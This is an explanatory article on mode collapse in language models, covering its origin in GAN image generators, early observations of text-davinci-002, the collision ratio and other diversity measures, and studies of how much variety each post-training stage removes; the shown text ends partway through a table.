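# Mode collapse in language models: what it is, what harm it does, and how it differs from mode covering

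## What is mode collapse, and where did the idea come from?

Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the output of a generative model, a machine-learning model that produces new text, images or other data. The model keeps giving a few kinds of output where many would be good. For example, a chatbot might answer a hundred requests for a joke with the same half-dozen jokes. In statistics, a mode is a region of high probability in a distribution. For text, it is a kind of answer that the model gives often. Whether a model has collapsed depends on what it is compared with, such as the range of answers that people give or that the same model gave earlier in its training. Researchers first described the fault in image generators in the 2010s. The term spread to language models in 2022 through a forum post, whose author corrected its account of the cause eleven days later.

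### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Because the draws are random, one prompt has a distribution of possible answers, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

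The user can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, until near zero the program always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. The order of the tokens stays the same at any temperature. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would have about 78, 20 and 2 per cent at a temperature of 0.5, and about 47, 33 and 19 per cent at a temperature of 2.

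The scores themselves come from training. In pre-training, developers fit the model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever ways such texts tend to go on. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner, by several methods that developers often combine:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example answers, which people or other models have written.
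- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing answers. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons, then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.
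- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Mode collapse is different from the similarly named model collapse, and from overfitting and memorisation. Model collapse happens when each new model trains largely on the output of earlier ones, so that rare material disappears over the generations. It can lead to a loss of variety, but a model can also lose variety without any machine-written text in its training data. An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples that do not carry over to new data, but its output may be as varied as those examples. Memorisation is the reproduction of training data, and it can also occur without a loss of variety, since a model could memorise a thousand poems and recite all of them equally often.

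### The origin in image generators

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed a way of generating images by training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data rather than the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart and the generator to make the discriminator get it wrong. The paper compares this to a contest between police and counterfeiters. In theory the contest has a single solution, at which the generator reproduces the full variety of the real data and the discriminator's output is one half for every image.

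Goodfellow and colleagues already warned that, in practice, a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator can map many different random inputs to the same image. They named this "the Helvetica scenario". Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) calls it mode collapse and ranks it as probably the most important problem with the method. Complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common, with a generator producing many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. *An Introduction to Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) gives an example with handwritten digits. A generator may produce only one of the ten digits, or it may produce all ten but draw each in a single perfect form, although people write them in many styles.

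Mode collapse can happen even though the theoretical solution has full variety, because the discriminator in the original design rates each image on its own. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that if the discriminator is held fixed, the generator does best by producing the highest-rated image every time, whatever the random input. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator shifts to another. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* reproduces a toy experiment in which the data formed several clusters on a plane, and the generator cycled among them one at a time without ever covering them all at once.

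Goodfellow suspected that the order of optimisation caused mode collapse. In theory, the generator is optimised against a discriminator that has already fully adapted to it, but training both in small steps often behaves as if the order were reversed. He doubted that the choice of cost function was the cause, because generators trained to minimise quite different measures of mismatch also collapsed. One remedy that worked was to have the discriminator compare each image with a batch of others, so that it could detect generated images by their similarity to each other.

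Ordinary language models have no discriminator, but researchers applied the name to them because the symptom looked similar. The mechanism is partly similar too. The reward model in standard RLHF scores each answer separately, so it cannot penalize an answer for repeating others.

### janus's observations of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, brought the idea to language models in November 2022. Its pseudonymous author, janus, did the work at Conjecture, an AI-safety company. The post compares davinci, a GPT-3 base model from OpenAI, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI has since retired both models, giving developers until 4 January 2024 to move off its older models of this family (*GPT-4 API general availability*).

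janus put an odd question to both models, "Are bugs real?". The base model's answers went in many directions. text-davinci-002 replied again and again, at a temperature of 1, that there is no one answer to this question, and its probability for most of the tokens along the way was very high, frequently above 99 per cent. "Are AIs real?" drew nearly the same template. janus's first guess was a narrow one, that the fine-tuning data had contained tactful replies to controversial questions and that the model applied them too widely. The guess looked weaker after an experiment in fiction. janus had text-davinci-002 continue a story, in the style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, and the narrator kept leaving just as the plot got going. Fine-tuning data can hardly have held many stories like that one.

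Random numbers made the effect easier to see. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight bump at 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97. Rewording the request often changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, and that number's probability ranged from about 10 to 70 per cent. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002 gave a relatively flat distribution, flatter than davinci's. The model could therefore still produce varied answers, but question-and-answer formats, which resemble the fine-tuning data, were especially likely to suppress that variety.

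janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue from the edit. In one trial the edit was an inserted claim that people believe in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The continuation took up the new idea for a while and then closed with the same sentence as before, word for word: it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. janus called such endings attractors, a term from the study of dynamical systems for a state to which a process returns after a disturbance. A larger edit did break the pattern in one case. The post adds an anecdote from Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally trained too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the opening of the story, it ended up at a wedding party.

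### More than a lower temperature?

Several people suggested to janus that all this amounted to a lower effective temperature. If the extra training had multiplied every score by some factor, raising the temperature by the same factor would restore the earlier distribution. janus tried this on the question about bugs. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers barely changed. At 1.9, they soon became incoherent, but they still followed the old template until then. No setting restored the base model's range of sensible answers.

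As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose one token has 99 per cent of the probability, a sensible alternative has 0.99 per cent, and the remaining 0.01 per cent is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens that would make the sentence nonsense.

| Share of the probability | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.4 | Temperature 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant token | 99% | 94% | 41% |
| Sensible alternative | 1% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
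| 50,000 nonsense tokens together | 0.01% | 2.9% | 55% |

Raising the sampling temperature flattens the whole distribution, and nonsense tokens gain far more from this than a good alternative does. To repair a collapsed distribution, you would have to know which unlikely tokens deserve more weight.

The random numbers also suggest that more than the temperature changed. Changing the temperature cannot alter how tokens rank by probability, yet the ranking of numbers in text-davinci-002 appeared unrelated to the ranking in davinci. janus noted that text-davinci-002 was probably not trained from davinci and that code-davinci-002 was a more likely base, but the ranking did not match that model's either. Together, these results are good evidence of a change beyond temperature in this one model. The evidence for the stronger claim about attractors is only a handful of hand-edited texts.

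### The correction and the reply from Conjecture

The post first appeared as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), reporting that OpenAI had apparently not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF. According to documentation OpenAI released soon afterwards, the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

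That did not fully rule out RLHF as the cause. When a commenter on the *Update* asked where the highly rated outputs came from, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and their outputs had already narrowed, fine-tuning might only have copied that narrowness. OpenAI had not published enough to show whether this had happened.

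In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture took up the question in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). By then they could examine text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the spike at 97 was absent. They used entropy as their measure, a number that is high when probability is spread over many options and zero when one option is certain. Over four random-number prompts they found no consistent pattern of higher entropy in the base model. They also gave the lawyer's story to davinci, and in six of ten continuations somebody left, so the ending was not peculiar to the fine-tuned model. (They ran this at a temperature of 0.3, however, which narrows any model's output.)

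They also had a theoretical argument. The KL penalty in RLHF ties the trained model to its starting point, and two distributions with a small KL divergence between them cannot differ much in entropy. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such tie, so one might expect it to narrow a model more. The researchers conceded that the constants in their bound might be too large for it to matter. After OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4, they added that GPT-4 did show lower entropy after RLHF. Their remaining claims were fairly modest. They thought the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people on the forum believed, and they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than fine-tuning does.

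Commenters on the Conjecture reply raised two objections. The first was that it used the wrong base model, davinci instead of code-davinci-002. The researchers reran the comparison and got much the same results, except that they no longer saw a case where the base model had by far the lowest entropy.

The second objection was more fundamental. One commenter argued that entropy over the next token can miss the sameness that readers notice, because a story can take many different turns, each about equally probable, and still end at the wedding. The same commenter had spent hours generating Japanese verse and found text-davinci-002 flexible in topic and form, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. This is one person's impression, but it is compatible with the numerical results, since a model can choose numbers evenly and still write only one sort of poem. The commenter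 proposed comparing whole texts by meaning. A Conjecture researcher had already tried this with OpenAI's embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, but gave up because similar answers came out far apart.

The term spread anyway, and people began to use it more loosely. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, applies it to the loss of diversity or creativity after RLHF or instruction tuning, and lists the recognisable "Midjourney look" of AI-generated pictures as a symptom.

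## How much loss of variety counts as collapse?

janus judged text-davinci-002 against a base model, but that is only one possible yardstick. Someone who asks for a random number presumably wants an even spread, which the base model did not quite give either. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity score means little without a reference distribution.

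### Choosing a comparison

The base model is the natural comparison for seeing what post-training did. But some of the base model's variety consists of mistakes and digressions, which are not worth having.

A human population is a suitable baseline for a model that stands in for people, for instance as a simulated survey respondent. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, used a similar baseline, the human-written data that a model had probably learned from. They picked an attribute, such as the sentiment of a book review or the algorithm in a program, and defined generative monoculture as less variation in that attribute in the model's output than in the human data. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adopts their definition. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that a human comparison requires the analyst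 to commit to a particular population and a notion of human diversity. Human data free of model-written text are also getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and did not use it as a baseline.

An even spread over good answers suits dice rolls, baby names and brainstorming. But somebody has to decide which answers are good, and nobody can list all the good ones for a task like writing a poem.

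Whether a model counts as collapsed can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a model asked for a whole number from 1 to 10 picks 7 in 30 per cent of its answers and each of the other numbers in about 8 per cent. People choose each number at the same rates, while the base model picks 7 in 60 per cent of its answers and spreads the rest evenly. A simple way to compare the three is to measure how often two independent answers from the same source match.

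| Comparison distribution | Matches in the comparison | Matches in the model | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 10% | 14% | Collapsed |
| People | 14% | 14% | About right |
| Base model | 38% | 14% | More varied than the comparison |

### The collision ratio

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this matching test into a definition. The collision probability $C$ of a distribution is the chance that two independent draws from it are equal, which is the sum of its squared probabilities. The collision ratio $R$ divides the model's by the comparison's:

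$$C(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)^2, \qquad R=\frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{comparison})}$$

An $R$ above 1 means mode collapse, and an $R$ below 1 means over-dispersion, which is more variety than in the comparison distribution. In the example above, $R$ is 1.4 against the even spread, 1 against people and 0.4 against the base model. Skobelev and colleagues set no minimum severity, so an $R$ of 1.05 is collapse by their definition, even if no user would notice it. They call the comparison distribution the "target". In research on training objectives, the same word means the distribution that an objective would produce if training optimised it perfectly.

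If ten jokes are equally likely in the comparison, its $C$ is 0.1. If a model tells one of them 90 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally among the other nine, its $C$ is about 0.81, so $R$ is about 8.1. The inverse of $C$ is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would give the same $C$. It is ten for the comparison and about 1.2 for the model.

Entropy, which the Conjecture researchers used, can also be converted into an effective number by taking its exponential, which gives the model about 1.7 jokes. A plain count gives ten, because all ten jokes still appear. All three figures are what ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare items. The plain count gives a joke told once in a thousand answers the same weight as any other, while the collision probability gives it almost none. Researchers disagree over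 whether a model can count as collapsed if it could still give every answer, but under the collision ratio it can.

$C$ cannot exceed 1, so $R$ cannot exceed the comparison's effective number of answers, which is 10 for the ten jokes. For a question with one right answer, $C$ in the comparison is 1, so $R$ cannot exceed 1. A model that always gives the right answer has an $R$ of 1, and one that sometimes errs has an $R$ below 1 and counts as over-dispersed. Because the limit depends on the task, an $R$ of 2 is severe where people's effective number of answers is 2.5 and mild where it is 50.

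The ratio also measures only the amount of variety. A model with ten equally likely jokes, none of which appear in the comparison, would have an $R$ of exactly 1, and so would a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question with one right answer. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026), a study of generated comments under online videos, therefore measures dispersion, which is how widely the generated comments spread, separately from coverage, which is how much of the human discussion they capture.

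### Survey answers and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues measured the ratio for four small instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. They used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers many countries. Each prompt listed a person's traits, such as age, sex and education, followed by a survey question with lettered options. The researchers read the model's probability for each letter directly instead of sampling answers. For the human comparison, they used real respondents with the same traits, at least 60 per question, and counted how many pairs gave the same answer.

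They ran a similar test on CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest problems with people's submitted solutions. Two complete programs are almost never identical, so they used a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of exact matches. They converted each program to a tree of its grammatical parts and counted the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, two accepted solutions to one problem had 34 parts each and differed by two edits, for a similarity of 0.97. The average similarity between two programs then replaces $C$.

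These were the median ratios before any further training:

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 1.04 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 0.84 |

Qwen3.5-4B was thus collapsed on all three surveys and over-dispersed on code. The code result is less certain, because only 13.5 per cent of the model's programs were valid Python before fine-tuning, against 99 per cent for gemma-3-4b-it, and the ratio covers only the valid ones. The models also ran with different default settings. Some of the extra variety may have come from wrong solutions, since the human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while a model's program only had to be valid Python.

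The researchers then fine-tuned each model on human answers, using from about ten to several million examples for the surveys. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10 per cent of 1. On CodeNet, some of the four medians rose towards 1 and others fell towards it, and they ended between 0.92 and 1.00. The human survey figures included people whose answers were in the training data, but the final medians were still close to 1, between 1.01 and 1.08, when measured against people left out of it. The models had trained on the same questions, so the experiment shows that a model can learn how widely people spread their answers to questions it has seen. It doesn't show that a model can learn how varied to be on new ones.

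Small amounts of data sometimes made things worse. Qwen3.5-2B started almost exactly at the human level on the GSS, rose to 2.22 during early fine-tuning and then came back down. Skobelev and colleagues explain how this can happen by imagining many separate fits, each to a different sample of the same size. If $p$ is the comparison distribution and $b$ is the difference between the average fitted distribution and $p$, the expected ratio is

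$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1+\frac{1}{C(p)}\left[\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p^{\top}b\right]$$

The variance is the total amount by which the fitted probabilities differ from one fit to another, and it always raises $R$. Suppose you estimate a fair coin's probabilities from a single toss, so that each fit predicts all heads or all tails. The average prediction over many such fits is fair, so $b$ is zero, but each fit has a $C$ of 1 where the coin has 0.5, so $R$ is 2. The squared bias also raises $R$. The last term can raise or lower $R$, and it is negative when the fits tend to give too little probability to the comparison's most likely answers.

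The researchers measured all three terms by training 10,000 tiny models on each of two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, models that began from random weights were over-dispersed at the smallest sample sizes and collapsed at most of the larger ones. So, at least in these settings, supervised fine-tuning on human answers does not inherently push models towards collapse.

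### How far the theory reaches

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the comparison distribution cannot differ much from it in variety:

$$\left|C(\text{model})-C(\text{comparison})\right|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{comparison}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

The KL divergence here measures how much less probable the model makes the comparison's answers than the comparison does, averaged over those answers. Supervised fine-tuning on samples from the comparison trains the model to reduce this divergence. If the divergence approaches zero, the gap between the two collision probabilities must too.

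The guarantee is often too weak to use. Two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1. In the ten-joke example, the divergence is about 1.76, which gives a bound of 1.33, while the actual gap is 0.71. Long answers make this worse because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over a 300-token answer. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for their CodeNet results.

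The bound is weaker still for the ratio. With a divergence of 0.01, the collision probabilities may differ by up to 0.1. $R$ could then be as high as 2 if the comparison has ten equally likely answers, and as high as 101 if it has a thousand. The bound also guarantees nothing about training that aims at something other than imitating the comparison, as RLHF does, because the best possible model under such an objective may itself be narrower than people are.

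### When two answers are the same

Measuring variety in free text requires deciding which differences count, because two jokes can have the same punchline in different words. This problem doesn't arise with survey options, which either match or don't. For free text, researchers use lexical, semantic and functional measures.

Lexical measures compare wording. Distinct-n, as *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) defines it, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of such sequences. Long answers score lower because they repeat more sequences, and an adjusted version corrects for this. The result also depends on which lexical measure is used. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people used their vocabulary more evenly than any model when completing sentences,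 and came second to Gemini 2.5 at one high-temperature setting on word association. But they were only average on measures of how much answers concentrated on a few words.

Semantic measures compare meaning, usually through embeddings. The most common is the mean pairwise distance. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which embeds all the answers to one prompt, calculates the cosine distance between every pair (one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings), and averages over the pairs and then over prompts. Another approach sorts answers into classes of ideas and calculates the entropy over the classes. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that this semantic entropy correlated unevenly with mainly lexical measures, as expected if they capture different things.

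The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022). For $n$ texts, you build a table $K$ of the similarity of every text to every other, with 1 for a text compared with itself, and divide it by $n$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result add up to 1 and express how much each independent direction of variation contributes. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

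$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

Ten identical texts have a Vendi Score of 1, and ten completely dissimilar texts have a score of 10. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other Hill numbers, so analysts can choose how much weight to give rare items.

The Vendi score and the mean distance can disagree about which set is more diverse. Suppose one set of ten answers contains two texts with nothing in common, five copies of each. Another contains ten different texts, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The mean distance is higher for the repetitive set, at 0.56 compared with 0.50. The Vendi score is lower for the repetitive set, at 2.0 compared with about 5.3.

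Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built series of datasets that differed only in the number of categories, in how evenly the items were spread over them, or in how far apart the categories lay, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives in all three respects, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its results depended on the embedding model, however, and this test used Wikipedia sentences rather than chatbot answers. The average similarity that stands in for $C$ in the CodeNet experiment is one minus a mean pairwise distance, so those ratios may share some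 of its faults.

Functional measures count answers as different only if a user would consider them different. *NoveltyBench* (2025) is a set of requests that allow many good replies, and a model's score is the number of functionally distinct answers among ten samples. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), the benchmark's developers had people label 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or not and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The program goes through the answers in order and starts a new class whenever an answer matches no earlier one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) averaged 2.04 classes in ten answers. The joke-telling model with an $R$ of 8.1 would average almost the same, about 1.95, compared with 6.5 for the even spread. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the count by the number of samples. Scores from different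 sample sizes still aren't comparable, because new classes become rarer as samples accumulate.

### A disputed case: metaphors about time

The most prominent recent claim of collapse depends heavily on the choice of threshold and baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Across a wider set of prompts, they treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using the similarity between answers to different prompts as the baseline.

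Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed part of the original data. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of only about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same prompt look alike by comparison. The researchers then compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

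They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to in 750 new answers from 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. Some models gave several metaphors in one answer, which raised the effective number of comparisons to 6.2 when all of them were counted. Among answers with only one metaphor, it was 1.9. The answers showed one dominant idea with a long tail, rather than two clusters. It is unclear whether this amounts to collapse, because the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time and nobody has measured how often people would choose it.

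### One prompt, many prompts and many models

Variety can also disappear within the answers to a single prompt or across prompts. A model that writes one fixed poem for each of a hundred animals has no variety per prompt but plenty across prompts. Wu and colleagues found narrowing across prompts in reviews of 742 books. On a sentiment scale from 0 to 1, human reviewers' averages for each book ranged from very negative to very positive, while reviews by Llama-2-chat, a model from 2023, averaged above 0.85 for nearly every book. Skobelev and colleagues compute $R$ for each prompt before taking a median, because pooling the prompts first would count differences between questions as variety in the answers.

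*Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* uses the term in another sense, for repetition and narrowing within a single long text. A model could get stuck repeating itself in every answer and still produce answers that differ from one another.

The variety within each model doesn't determine the variety across a group of models. If ten chatbots each tell a different single joke, all ten have collapsed, yet their users collectively hear ten jokes. If the chatbots instead share the same large repertoire, each is varied, but using several of them adds no new jokes. Jiang and colleagues looked for such overlap by pooling all 1,250 answers to a prompt and taking the 50 most similar, which came from about 8 of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that this number would be 1 if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if they were indistinguishable, but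 no one knows what to expect from 25 independent and varied writers.

Jo and colleagues show that claims about agreement between models depend heavily on the baseline. They tested whether models are right and wrong on the same multiple-choice questions more often than chance predicts. Two models that each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly should, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 68 per cent. But if every question is either easy for all models or hard for all models, the two could agree on every question without influencing each other or sharing any quirk. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the results of 72 models on about 14,000 questions, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected.

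That does not prove the models are independent, because the estimate of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method counts the question as hard instead of detecting the blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement fell to the level of noise, and it returned as they added models from other developers. They could not tell whether the 72 models were independent or too alike for the test to detect their similarity.

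## How much variety does post-training remove, and can it be recovered?

Post-training can remove well over half of a base model's variety. In one of the most detailed studies, two fully post-trained models kept only 34 and 38 per cent of it, measured by how far their answers differed in meaning. Part of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, which few users would want back. Changing the prompt can recover some of the rest, as can further training on broader data.

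### Which training stage is to blame?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that RLHF models performed better than supervised fine-tuned models on inputs unlike their training data, but produced much less varied output. In summarisation, the output was less varied both for a single prompt and across prompts. This was evidence against the view of the Conjecture researchers, who had doubted that RLHF was especially to blame.

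O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a series of models under controlled conditions and measured variety after each step. They separated the variety in a model's predictions for the next token from the variety in its complete answers, and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently. The two can diverge, as in the Conjecture commenter's example of stories that always end at a wedding. (EleutherAI, a research group, lists the paper on its website as *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which shows how easily the two terms get mixed up.)

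Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, objected that earlier studies had blamed particular training methods without examining the training data. They turned to Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers release the data and a copy of the model after every stage. The researchers tested 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other twelve came from three lines of training:

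- The Think line produces a reasoner, which writes out a chain of thought before its final answer. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then RLVR follow.
- The Instruct line produces an assistant that answers directly. It goes through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples come from more sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models, and contain no written reasoning.
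- The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has six versions, which differ in their rewards or in how long they trained.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, computer code, mathematics, factual questions, instruction following, stories and contested values. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any chain of thought before comparing them. Their main measure was the mean pairwise distance between embeddings. These are the average changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's variety:

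| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The developers started the Instruct line's SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Average variety had therefore already fallen to 38 per cent of the base level, a drop the Instruct figures don't show. It rose back to 62 per cent when the developers trained on the broader data. On the median task, this second round of SFT recovered 40 per cent of the variety the first had removed. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks.

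This fits the finding of Skobelev and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently push a model towards collapse. A model trained on the output of two teachers learns to write like them. But the comparison doesn't show that the number of teachers is the cause, because the Instruct data also differed in content and left out the reasoning, and retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. The comparison also covers only one model family at one size. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* likewise attributes the narrowing to fine-tuning data that are less varied than the pre-training data, and reports that the problem gets worse in larger models.

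DPO removed a lot of variety from Instruct and very little from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this is because Think had little variety left to remove. If a model has already narrowed so far that the preferred and rejected answers are both close to its usual one, the two differ too little for the model to learn much from DPO. On three of the mathematics and code tasks, DPO even made Think's answers slightly more varied.

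The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks because most of these models had hardly improved on the base model, and so had little opportunity to narrow. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56 per cent right at the first attempt and the six RL-Zero versions got between 50 and 61 per cent, while Instruct got 80 per cent and Think got 93 per cent. One RL-Zero version did learn to program, solving about 67 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. Its overall variety on those problems was slightly above the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with an average distance between them of 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

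### More varied wording, less varied meaning

The answers grew more alike in meaning, but their wording usually became more varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety of wording with a length-adjusted version of distinct-n. Averaged over the 15 tasks, this score rose from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12. The contrast was sharpest in stories, where the wording score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

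To see how this is possible, suppose a model summarises the same news story twice:

- "The council closed the library to save money."
- "Facing a budget gap, local officials shut their town's reading room."

The summaries have no words in common, so they score as very different on a count of word sequences. Their embeddings would probably be close together, because they report the same event. A fluent model can rephrase one idea in many ways.

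Post-training may have raised the wording score for stories partly by reducing repetition within each story. The score pools all 16 answers, so it also falls when a single answer repeats itself, and base models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures. The base model's score for stories was 0.36 at a temperature of 1 and 0.23 at the temperature used for the comparison. Wording became less varied, though, in the finished Think model on five tasks: school mathematics, algebra, both code-writing tests and one of the three summarisation tests.

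A third measure makes the loss look much smaller. The researchers had a classifier judge whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other. A score of 0 means that the answers imply each other, 1 that they are logically neutral, and anything higher that they contradict each other on balance. Across the twelve tasks where this measure makes sense, the average fell from 1.03 for the base model to 0.93 for Think and 0.86 for Instruct. The losses of more than 60 per cent are therefore specific to embedding distance, which Su and colleagues advise against using. The Vendi score also fell sharply, from about 3.4 effective kinds of answer to 1.8, but the researchers calculated it from the same embeddings, so it isn't independent confirmation.

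The measures are hardest to reconcile on questions about contested values. The embedding distance between Think's answers fell by 78 per cent, yet on balance the answers still contradicted one another slightly. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the answers reflected several points of view or were just inconsistent.

### How much of the loss was errors?

A model can become less varied simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a question ten times, giving the same correct answer five times and five different wrong answers. If the distance between two answers is 0 when they are identical and 1 otherwise, the average distance over all 45 pairs is 0.78. After training, all ten answers are correct and identical, so the average falls to 0. This measure shows a total loss of variety, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

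Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with automatic checks. They calculated the average distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, then between only the correct ones, for prompts with at least two correct answers. They count the part of the fall that remains among correct answers as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors. Some of their shares don't match the averages they published. The right-hand column below comes from subtracting those averages for the finished Instruct model.

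| Task | Genuine narrowing, as reported | From the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 83% | 91% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57–64%, for all three mathematics tasks | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | see above | 70% |
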